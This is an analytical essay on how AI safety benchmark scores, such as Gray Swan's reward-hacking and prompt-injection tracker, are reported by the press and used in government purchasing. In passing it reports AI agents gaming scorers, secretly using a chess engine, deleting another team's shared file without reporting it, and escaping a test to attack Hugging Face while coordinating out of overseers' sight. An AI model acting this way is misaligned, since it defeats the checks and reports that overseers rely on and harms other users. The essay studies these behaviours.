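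Coverage is uneven. The front page lists 54 models for chemical and biological misuse but only 20 for reward hacking. The report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra contains 16 results, while the one on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, dated a day later, contains eight.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site, gives the fullest press account of the reward hacking test. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

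Such an act could be cheating or carelessness, depending partly on the instructions. Outsiders can't check whether each scenario's rules were clear, because Gray Swan keeps its test items private.

An experiment with an earlier version of Astra suggests that the clarity of a prompt can matter a great deal. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated another developer's test in which the model played chess against a strong program. The prompt's stated aim was to evaluate "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never disclosed the engine in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra used the engine in none of five further games. Five games is a small sample, but the drop is much too large to be chance. A benchmark could therefore have given Astra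 a cheating rate of 100 percent or zero, depending on which prompt it used.

### How many runs lie behind 0.8 percent

GPT-6.2 Astra came first with a rate of 0.8 percent. According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. Some scenarios probably have several variants, which would put the total above 125 runs. If each had only one, a single run would be 0.8 percent of the total, and other models could not have scored 1.1 and 4.1 percent, since neither is a multiple of 0.8.

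Gray Swan averages a model's cheating rates across all 25 scenarios, so the score is easier to interpret when multiplied by 25. A model that cheated every time in that many scenarios, and never in the others, would get the same score.

| Model | Cheating rate | Equivalent in scenarios, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1.0 |
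| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 4.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15.7 |

Astra's whole score could come from one scenario in which it cheated one time in five. Its lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is about four-fifths of a scenario, so one extra scenario in which Astra cheated and Fable did not could have erased it. The gap between Astra and Sol is even smaller, at 0.3 points. One more instance of cheating in a scenario with only five runs would add 0.8 points to a model's score.

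Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5 a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. The interval ends just below Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0 percent, but that score is uncertain too. If Neon's margin of error is at least as large, the gap between the two models is no more than about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance. Since both models were tested on the same scenarios, comparing their results scenario by scenario might distinguish them better.

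The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking remains clear even under a much more conservative calculation. If repeated runs added no information, each model would have only 25 observations. The Wilson interval would then be 0 to 15 percent for Astra, 43 to 79 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 33 to 69 percent for Grok 4.7. The last two overlap, so even last place is uncertain. The tracker's results support the claim that Astra cheats much less than Flash in scenarios like these, but a buyer can't use them to determine which of the top few models is the most honest.

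### One story in several languages

TechCrunch, which had an exclusive interview with Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter, published the story that most of the others are based on. InternetUA's Ukrainian version reproduces its charts and its closing list of six companies that TechCrunch had asked for comment. The financial site 东方财富网 published a Chinese version, *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), on the morning of December 2, with the same figures in almost the same order. The Albanian headline, 24 ore's *Agjentët e OpenAI dhe Anthropic mashtrojnë shumë më pak se rivalët* (2026), means that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents cheat much less than their rivals, and Faisal's headline has the same meaning.

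The Ukrainian and Chinese versions both describe Gray Swan's "ordinary" tasks as complex, as does Cawley's TechRadar headline of December 6. Three outlets are unlikely to have made the same change independently. It probably first appeared in TechCrunch's story, and each later version repeated it.

None of these outlets ran a test of its own. They did differ in how much of Gray Swan's explanation they kept:

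| Detail | InternetUA | 东方财富网 | Faisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 scenarios | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Five repeats of each variant | No | No | Yes |
| A confidence interval | No | No | For one model |
| Results on prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gray Swan pays for its public tests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gray Swan also sells tests to developers | No | No | Yes |

All three copied the main percentages correctly. The mistakes were about what the percentages measured. Faisal kept the most detail but also made the clearest mistakes. He wrote that Astra "gamed the system in just 0.8% of scenarios", but the figure is a share of runs. There were 25 scenarios, so 0.8 percent of them would be a fifth of one scenario.

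His other error was larger, and concerned prompt injection, the kind of attack that CAISI tested as agent hijacking. InternetUA correctly reports a 94.3 percent chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In Faisal's version, attackers succeeded "in 94.3% of 15 attempts", which would be about 14 successes. If the attacks were independent and equally strong, a success rate of only 17 percent for each would be enough to produce the correct figure:

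1 − (1 − 0.17)¹⁵ ≈ 0.94

Kolter's remarks also became more general. In the Ukrainian version, he says that a company running an open-weight model on its own computers for its staff or customers wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. Faisal kept only the end of the quotation, which then reads as advice to everyone. The Chinese version left Kolter out.

The Ukrainian and Chinese articles attribute the low cheating rates to the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but their headlines name only the companies. Claude Opus 5, an older Anthropic model, cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, more than Gemini 4 Neon. Google has one model at 8.0 percent and another at 62.8 percent. A customer choosing by company could easily get a model that cheats more than the headline implied. Cawley's headline did specify the newest models, but the line beneath it was a question about whether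 this was "the end of reward hacking", which is odd given that two models in the test cheated more than half the time.

All three versions illustrate reward hacking with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Faisal adds that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. The incident shows that reward hacking can do real damage. But it involved a large group of agents, and a rate measured on 25 scenarios can't show how likely another such attack is. It also happened at OpenAI, whose newer models now have the lowest scores.

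On December 2, the day after the launch, Gray Swan updated its charts, added prompt injection results and credited Meta on the reward hacking benchmark. Some of the coverage predates these changes and describes a slightly different page from the one online now.

### Whether the order holds on other tests

On the front page, three recent models have scores for the same three benchmarks, and they rank in the same order on all three. Lower scores are better in every column.

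| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

This is weaker support for a general safety ranking than it looks. The two misuse benchmarks both measure resistance to jailbreaks, so their results are likely to agree, and two of the three models come from one developer.

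The ranking is different for prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with 2.3 and 2.5 percent chances that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed, and the Claude models were close behind, according to InternetUA. On reward hacking, the Gemini 4 models had scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, behind all seven leaders. A reporter who started with prompt injection could have used the same tracker on the same day to write that Google's agents were the safest. That story would have been more useful to a company that wants an agent to read incoming email.

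Open-weight models did poorly on both prompt injection and reward hacking. On prompt injection, they were much worse than the closed models. Nemotron was also the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November contest, where 11.4 percent of attack attempts on it succeeded, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra. On reward hacking, the four open-weight models scored between 16.6 and 44.1 percent, but two closed models finished below them.

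Even two tests of cheating can rank developers differently. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that in the AI Security Institute's July study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. Gray Swan's test ranked four OpenAI models ahead of Anthropic's best. The tests used different models and tasks, so both results can be right, but they don't support a lasting claim about which company's models are more honest.

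### Report cards that combine many indicators

If a ranking depends on the benchmark used, one remedy is to combine many benchmarks. The best-known attempt is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It grades companies, whereas Gray Swan scores models. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, using 35 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute collected evidence from public documents and a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts gave the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud a D or D−. No company did better than a D on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI far more capable than people.

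Combining indicators reduces the influence of any one badly written test. It also makes the result harder to game, since a developer that trains its model to pass one benchmark improves only a small part of the grade. But the gain is smaller than the number 35 suggests, because indicators tend to share errors. The formula for repeated runs applies here too. If the errors of any two indicators had a correlation of 0.3, then 35 indicators would be worth about as much as three independent ones:

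35 / (1 + 34 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1

Disclosure is a likely source of error shared across domains, because a company that publishes little gives the graders less to credit in several of them, even if its private practices are good. Marking such a company down is defensible, since outsiders have no reason to trust what they can't see, but the grade then measures openness as well as safety. Critics can also point to the institute's campaigning. The panel is independent, but the institute chooses the indicators and assembles the evidence, and another organisation might have given existential safety less prominence.

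An average can also hide a serious weakness. The index draws on Stanford's HELM Safety results, in which DeepSeek R1 averaged 0.87 over five tests despite scoring only 0.47 on HarmBench, so it must have averaged 0.97 on the other four. The index uses that 0.87 as one of 35 indicators, so R1's trouble with harmful requests barely shows in the overall result.

Whoever combines several test results into one score also has to choose how to weight them. In an invented example, model G cheats in 4 percent of runs and is hijacked by attackers in 10 percent of tests, while model H cheats in 12 percent of runs and is hijacked in 2.5 percent of tests. With equal weights, G has the better (lower) average, 7.0 against 7.25. If cheating counts for 40 percent and hijacking for 60, H has the better average, 6.3 against 7.6. Neither weighting is wrong, since a company whose agents write code unsupervised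 might prefer the first, and one whose agents open strangers' emails might prefer the second.

The problem remains even if nobody chooses weights, because a plain average gives the most influence to the test with the widest spread of scores. On Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, the best and worst models are 92 points apart when attackers have 15 attacks. With a single attack, again assuming the attacks are independent, the gap would be about 17 points. A technical choice about one benchmark, the number of attacks, would therefore also determine how much that benchmark counted in a plain average.

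A rating of developers' safety frameworks, also from December 2025, is narrower and easier to inspect. These frameworks are the documents in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 percent. This comparison is more informative than the ranking because it distinguishes between practices companies could copy from each other and those none of them has yet worked out. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

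The framework scores apply to documents, so a company could raise its score by rewriting its framework without changing how it tests its models. Gray Swan's tracker records what models did in its scenarios, but a low cheating rate doesn't show whether the developer would delay a release if the next model did worse.

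## Studies of science news: where claims become stronger

In the coverage of Gray Swan's tracker, exaggeration probably began with a journalist, while in the DeepSeek case it was already present in Cisco's own summary. Two cases are too few to show which step usually makes a claim stronger. Researchers have measured this on a much larger scale for health news, where university press offices write the announcements that many reporters work from.

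### Press releases and the stories that follow them

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the scientific papers they announced and the 668 news stories that covered them. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it gave more direct advice than the paper did, made a stronger causal claim from a study that had found only a correlation, or applied the results of research on animals or cells to people when the paper had not. Coders rated causal claims on a seven-point scale. A statement that wine "is associated with" cancer ranked low, "might increase" ranked higher, and "increases" ranked highest.

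| Type of claim | Releases that went beyond the paper | Stories exaggerated when the release was | Stories exaggerated when the release was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| People from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The researchers also reported odds ratios, which are easy to exaggerate. The odds ratio for causal claims was 20, although stories were only 4.5 times as likely to overstate the finding after an exaggerated release (81%) as after other releases (18%). The odds ratio is higher because it compares the number of exaggerated stories for every accurate one, which was about 4.3 after exaggerated releases (81/19) and about 0.22 after other releases (18/82). Dividing the first figure by the second gives roughly 20.

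The rates show where most of the exaggeration started only when combined with the number of stories. About 75 stories overstated a causal claim that the release had also overstated, and about 30 overstated one that the release had not. So roughly seven in ten of these exaggerations were already in the release. The share was about three-quarters for advice and 86 percent for animal and cell studies. The rest probably began with journalists or in a separate release from the scientific journal.

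Sumner and colleagues held scientists mainly responsible for the exaggeration, because scientists normally approve a press release before it goes out. The study was observational, and some papers may lead press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently. It also measured exaggeration against each paper's wording, so it could not detect exaggeration in the paper itself.

In all three categories, exaggerated releases were about seven percentage points more likely to get at least one story, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out an advantage of 20 points.

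Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015, in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. The results for causal claims were almost the same as in the original study, with 82 percent of stories exaggerating when the release had and 16 percent when it hadn't. The link also held for animal research, but it disappeared for advice. The coding may explain this, because if a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer added a warning not to eat too much, the coders counted the warning as exaggerated advice.

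Bratton and colleagues again found no significant gain in coverage from exaggeration, but they cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. The interval, 1.02 to 2.04, only just excludes no effect. In an experiment they also describe, neither stronger claims nor caveats affected which releases trainee journalists chose. The trainees mostly cited the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. Whether exaggeration increases coverage is therefore still uncertain.

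Between the two studies, the share of press releases that wrongly implied a result about people fell from 36 to 21 percent. Over that period, most of the universities signed an agreement to mention animal research in their releases. The decline after such a narrow promise is encouraging, though the timing doesn't prove that the agreement caused it.

### A trial of more cautious press releases

If journalists copy the wording of press releases, changing the releases should change the news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with nine British press offices. They randomly assigned each of the offices' 312 draft releases to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. For another, they suggested an explicit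 statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could reject any suggestion. Two researchers who did not know the group assignments then coded 2,257 news stories.

The researchers compared releases both by random assignment, regardless of whether press offices followed the suggestions, and by the wording journalists received.

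| Share of news with | Suggestion made / not made (randomised) | Wording present / absent in release (not randomised) |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

In the randomised comparison, only the four-point improvement in headlines was statistically significant, and it came mainly from the group that received both suggestions. The control releases were already cautious, which left little room to detect a larger effect. Among releases on observational studies, 82 percent of the main claims matched the evidence without the researchers' help, compared with 91 percent where they had offered it. Press offices had become more careful since 2014 and 2015, a change the same researchers later examined in *Causal overstatements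 reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020).

The larger differences in the right-hand column could partly reflect the kinds of studies that careful press offices promote, but that probably doesn't explain the last row. Journalists almost never explained on their own that a study could not establish cause, so a story that did so had almost certainly taken the explanation from the press release. Four stories in five left it out even when the release included it.

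Press officers may worry that caution reduces coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55 percent of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate claims. When the researchers suggested an explicit statement about causation, 53 percent made the news, compared with 56 percent when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the comparison was too weak to detect much change in the stories, so it could also have missed a loss of coverage. The confidence interval for the more accurate claims is compatible with a drop from 55 to about 46 percent. Of the releases that contained a statement about causation, 66 percent made the news, compared with 52 percent of the others, but press offices may have added caveats mostly to studies they expected to be popular.

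### From health studies to AI safety scores

The most useful lesson for AI evaluators is that their own summaries affect news coverage. A reporter who has an hour to write about a benchmark is likely to reuse the announcement's comparisons, as several did with Cisco's. If a result applies only to a staged scenario, the evaluator should include that condition in the headline and the main claim, because reporters will probably leave out a caveat that appears further down. Two of the exaggerations that the health studies found have close counterparts in AI. Applying the results of a staged blackmail test to everyday use is like applying results from mice to people. Cisco's suggestion that cheap training had weakened R1's safeguards was a causal claim that its test could not support.

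The percentages don't apply to coverage of AI safety rankings. Sumner and colleagues could measure exaggeration because every press release had a peer-reviewed paper behind it. Cisco's blog post was both the report and the announcement, so researchers would have nothing more cautious to compare it with. The method would work better for a developer that publishes a long system card alongside a short launch post, because researchers could check whether the post, and then the news, made stronger claims than the card.

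Company posts can also mislead through their choice of comparison, without overstating any single result. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, published in July 2024, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan described several examples, mostly involving capability scores. Anthropic had compared its new Claude 3 Opus with the scores OpenAI published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier, although OpenAI had since released better versions. OpenAI announced that GPT-4o scored 88.7 percent on a general knowledge test when it could reason step by step, but the competing models had not been allowed to do so. Under the same conditions as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2 percent. Chan thought that specific claims about benchmark scores were almost always correct but that the headline claims built on them were often misleading.

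Chan's one safety example is a result that he thought OpenAI had understated. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, a task it split into five stages. Experts with GPT-4 did better at every stage. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests and made its threshold for statistical significance five times stricter, a standard way to avoid false alarms. It then reported no significant effect. Chan argued that the stages were parts of one task and that their combined effect was significant. The correction makes sense for testing whether GPT-4 helps with any particular stage, but it can hide a real effect on the whole task. A model's developer has a reason to make it look safe, while a security firm selling protection has a reason to make it look dangerous. Universities don't have quite the same opposing incentives, since they all want their discoveries to look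 important.

Some AI results also reach the public without an announcement, as when a tweet set off the outcry over Claude Opus 4 reporting its users. The Cardiff trial offers little guidance here because it tested changes to press releases, which professional journalists read before writing. Nobody appears to have measured how often people keep the caveat when they repeat a social media post.

### How findings about one model become findings about AI

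Papers can also lose information before any journalist sees them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. It examined whether the papers' conclusions were about the models tested or about "AI" in general, and how far those models were behind the best available. An AI model extracted the details, and the authors checked some of its judgements against their own coding.

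They estimate that 52.5 percent of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI as a category. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23 percent with each year of publication. In their hypothetical example, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small model, without reasoning or web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that "AI" does. The audit did not trace news stories, so it does not measure how often journalists make this mistake.

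The authors measured how far behind the models were with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best model in a typical paper was 10.45 points below the best publicly available model at the time of the test. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Only 18.4 percent of the papers with readable full text gave a test date, so the authors usually had to assume that testing took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed a full year instead, the gap fell to 3.83 points. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a known score, the gap was 3.52 points. The papers do tend to test older or weaker models, but 10.45 points is probably too high an estimate. All these figures describe the gap at the time of testing, and it will usually be wider for someone who reads the paper a year later.

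Readers often can't tell which model the researchers used. The audit classed 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Only 207 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others referred only to "ChatGPT", and the audit assigned them the old model by default. Settings were even harder to find. Among papers with full text that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2 percent stated whether it was on.

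These were studies of capability, where old results usually make current AI look weaker than it is. An old safety score could be wrong in either direction. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate of 96 percent would greatly overstate the rate for later Claude models on the same test. But more capable models have tended to do worse on some privacy benchmarks, so old scores on those could be too reassuring.

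Gringras and Salahshoor propose that authors state the exact model version, the kind of capability their claims are about and, where relevant, whether reasoning was turned on. They estimate that this would take about two sentences. Evaluators could easily do the same in an announcement, which would prevent mix-ups like the one between o1-preview and o1 in the Cisco coverage.

### What AI news emphasises

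Research on AI news has mostly studied its subjects and tone. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles and 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious people appeared in 38.6 percent of the Australian articles and 31.1 percent of the American ones.

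In the United States, coverage also varied with an outlet's politics. Outlets that a media-rating site classed as right-wing covered misuse in 43.1 percent of their articles, compared with 36.2 percent for left-wing outlets. For discrimination and toxic content, the figures were 36.1 and 24.9 percent. Outlets could raise opposite complaints within the same category, with right-wing outlets worrying about AI suppressing conservative views and left-wing outlets about it promoting extremism. On failures of AI systems, left-wing outlets wrote about guardrails that users could easily break, and right-wing outlets about the destruction of humanity. A jailbreak score could fit either story. But these contrasts are selected examples, and the right-wing outlets supplied only about 460 articles. The sample also left out articles behind paywalls, which probably include some of the most detailed technology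 reporting.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two AI models identified the lesson of each story. North American stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely to contain a lesson about caution, but the difference was 5.0 points among articles with a similar tone. North American news was more negative in general, and its AI stories were less negative than its other stories (33.1 against 40.8 percent). The researchers therefore attribute much of the caution to the region's style of journalism. Adjusting for tone may go too far, though, because a story about a real danger will be negative for that reason.

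*The guarded engagement loop*, a paper on why people hold back from using AI, summarises a large international study in which most AI headlines were neutral, but more were negative than positive.

None of this research examined how journalists report evaluation scores, and a search of preprints found no content analysis of the subject. Such a study would need to check whether each story gave the number of prompts, the model version tested, the scenario and the other models' results. The comparisons of stories about DeepSeek and Gray Swan cover some of these details, but they include only a handful of articles about results that were already prominent.

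### Effects on readers

Headlines about AI risk can change what people believe, at least slightly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophes, another about present-day harms and a third about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

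Reading headlines about AI catastrophes raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Participants remained more worried about present-day harms, such as misinformation and job losses, than about catastrophes. In one experiment, the catastrophe headlines seemed to make present-day harms look less serious, but this did not happen in the next experiment.

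These headlines were about AI in general. A story that a named chatbot failed every test might have a larger effect because readers can choose another product, or a smaller effect if they don't use that chatbot. Searches of preprints and the biomedical literature found no experiment on stories about evaluation results. In a simple experiment, researchers could show some readers that Model F failed 100 percent of tests, show others the same result with the number of prompts and competitors' scores, and then ask both groups whether the government should ban the model.

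The evidence on policy preferences is also indirect. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI policies in their second experiment, but the main text of their article doesn't report the result. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that support for regulation was higher among people who considered AI a high risk and among people who knew more about AI. Alarming headlines could therefore increase support for regulation by making AI seem more dangerous. But the survey did not test exposure to news, and people who already distrust AI may rate its risks higher and want stricter rules whatever they read.

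## Purchasing records: whether buyers use published safety scores

People who choose AI software for an organisation have more reason than most readers to look past a headline, and government buyers usually leave records. Those records can show that a safety score was available before a purchase, that the buyer cited it, or that it determined the outcome. Safety tests seem to have affected some US federal decisions, but the agencies ran those tests themselves. No known record shows that a published safety ranking determined a purchase, and officials justified even the bans on DeepSeek mainly by its handling of data.

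### Microsoft's safety leaderboards

Microsoft made the most direct attempt to put safety scores in front of buyers. It sells access to other developers' models through its Azure cloud service, where a leaderboard already ranked them by quality, cost and throughput (how much text a model processes in a given time). In June 2025 Sarah Bird, the company's head of responsible AI, announced a safety category for the leaderboard. The business site Verdict reported that customers would be able to "just directly shop and understand" the models.

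The plan named two benchmarks, and neither measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. ToxiGen contains hateful and harmless sentences that mention 13 minority groups, and Microsoft's *Select models using benchmarks* explains that it tests how well a model identifies the hateful ones. A model could do well on ToxiGen and still write hateful posts when asked. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests for knowledge that could help someone make weapons. A model that knows a lot of chemistry will look dangerous on this test even if it refuses every harmful request.

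Microsoft's leaderboards also use HarmBench, the set of requests from which Cisco drew its 50 prompts, and HarmBench does measure compliance. Microsoft splits the results into three rankings, one on crime and general harm, one on misinformation and harassment, and one on copyright violations. This helps buyers with different concerns, since a school might care most about harassment, while a publisher might care more about a chatbot that reproduces other people's books. Unlike on the ToxiGen chart, lower scores are better on these three.

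Microsoft still labels the leaderboards a preview and does not recommend them for production workloads. This is its usual warning about unfinished Azure features and concerns the tool's reliability more than the accuracy of the scores.

Microsoft's customers have access to safety scores, but it is unknown whether anyone has acted on them. In the week of the announcement, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety* said the leaderboard "is expected to influence" which models customers choose. Neither PYMNTS nor Verdict described a customer who had picked or rejected a model because of its safety score. Microsoft could test the forecast by comparing a model's sales before and after its score appeared, or by showing the safety rankings to a random half of its customers. It does not seem to have published either comparison.

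There also seems to be no published survey of how companies weigh public safety scores against their own tests. A bank, for example, can put 200 typical customer questions to each model on its shortlist, with the filters and instructions it will use in practice, which no leaderboard can do. But the bank may have used a leaderboard to draw up the shortlist, in which case the public score determined which models it never tested. A good survey would therefore ask about the models a company ruled out, at what stage and why, as well as about its final choice.

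### How federal agencies tested and bought Grok

Federal purchasing of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, is much better documented. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other US agencies can use. In summer 2025, its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the agency had set up an AI safety team and a process for approving "families" of models. The team tested how well models withstood attacks and whether they would spread hate speech.

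In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler replies on X. GSA had been planning a deal with xAI, but it fell through. FedScoop cited a Wired report in which two sources said they believed the posts were the reason. If they were right, safety did affect a purchase, but because of the chatbot's public behaviour rather than a benchmark score.

GSA then ran its own tests of Grok 3 and Grok 4. According to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, the safety team tried to reproduce the reported problems, looked for their root cause and checked for systematic bias. The chief data officer's office reviewed the results and decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. On September 25, GSA announced that agencies could buy it for 42 cents until March 2027.

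This is a clear case of an agency citing a safety test before a purchase. The test may have been decisive, since the approval followed from it. But the account comes from an unnamed GSA official who gave no prompt set, scorer or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell what results would have stopped the deal. GSA (2025) also promised an upgrade path to versions that meet federal cloud security standards, which protect an agency's data but do not show how the model responds to harmful requests.

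Outside rankings would have been less favourable. In the Stanford HELM results listed by the Future of Life Institute, Grok 4 had the lowest average of six models, at 0.84, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest, at 0.98. Most of the gap came from HarmBench. On the other four tests, Grok 4 would still have come last, but with an average of 0.95 against at least 0.96 for every other model. The release with these scores is dated October 2, a week after GSA's announcement, so it could not have informed the deal, though Grok 4 may have appeared in an earlier release.

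Critics of the purchase cited Grok's output rather than its rank. More than 30 advocacy groups asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, to withdraw Grok. They argued, in a case set out in Tech Policy Press, that the model had produced racist, antisemitic, conspiratorial and false material. A member of the coalition repeated the argument in Lawfare in March 2026. Several Democratic lawmakers also raised concerns with GSA, and FedScoop linked those concerns to Grok's antisemitic replies.

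In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, cited the latest evaluations of the four companies' models and argued that the models would probably fall short of the usual standards for military systems. The contracts went ahead. Her objection applied to all four companies, so it gave the Pentagon no reason to prefer one over another.

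### What officials did with their own warnings

Federal staff continued to test Grok after GSA's approval. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes several internal reviews, mostly on the word of unnamed people familiar with them. Together with FedScoop's account, it allows a rough grading of five decisions:

| Decision | Safety evidence | Its role in the decision |
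|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok under President Biden | Weak guardrails and too little attack testing by xAI | Among the reported reasons |
| Some parts of the Pentagon avoided Grok | A classified National Security Agency review from November 2024 | Reported to have deterred them |
| GSA offered Grok 4 to agencies in September 2025 | GSA's tests of Grok 3 and Grok 4 | Cited by a GSA official |
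| GSA kept Grok off USAi, its platform for trying out models | Safety concerns inside GSA | Reported as the main reason |
| The Pentagon prepared to add Grok to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform | Internal memos about safety problems | Available, but did not stop the plan |

The second and fourth decisions come closest to showing that a test changed an outcome. The National Security Agency had reviewed several models and found security problems in Grok that Claude and others did not have. GSA was selling Grok to other agencies, but its own platform, USAi, still offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, although GSA officials had been told to add xAI's logo to the site.

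The two positions conflict less than they seem to. GSA's internal report found that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". "Unguarded" presumably means without added filters or instructions. The September approval applied only within the safety team's guidelines, which may have required such protections, and a model that is unsafe without them can be acceptable once they are added.

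The technology site Futurism, summarising the Journal's report, wrote that these concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, replied that the agency had followed established procedures and rigorously evaluated every advanced model, including xAI's. At the Pentagon, the chief of responsible AI stepped down, in part because he thought safety had become an afterthought. His team had circulated memos questioning whether Grok met government ethics standards.

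Some officials also saw a use for Grok's willingness to comply. They found it effective at imitating an adversary, which helps in war games. A model that refuses to play a hostile commander would be less useful for this, even though it would score higher on a refusal benchmark.

The government's treatment of Anthropic is the clearest sign that safety scores did not drive these decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the second-highest average on the HELM tests, 0.97, just behind GPT-5. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, while xAI had agreed. The supplier with the lowest average kept its contracts, but GSA later removed Anthropic from USAi and from its main purchasing schedule, citing President Trump's directive to stop using the company's technology.

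### The claim that models value some lives more than others

Another kind of score became part of the argument about which models the government should buy. In February 2025, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues) reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated this ratio from many simpler choices and never asked the model for it directly.

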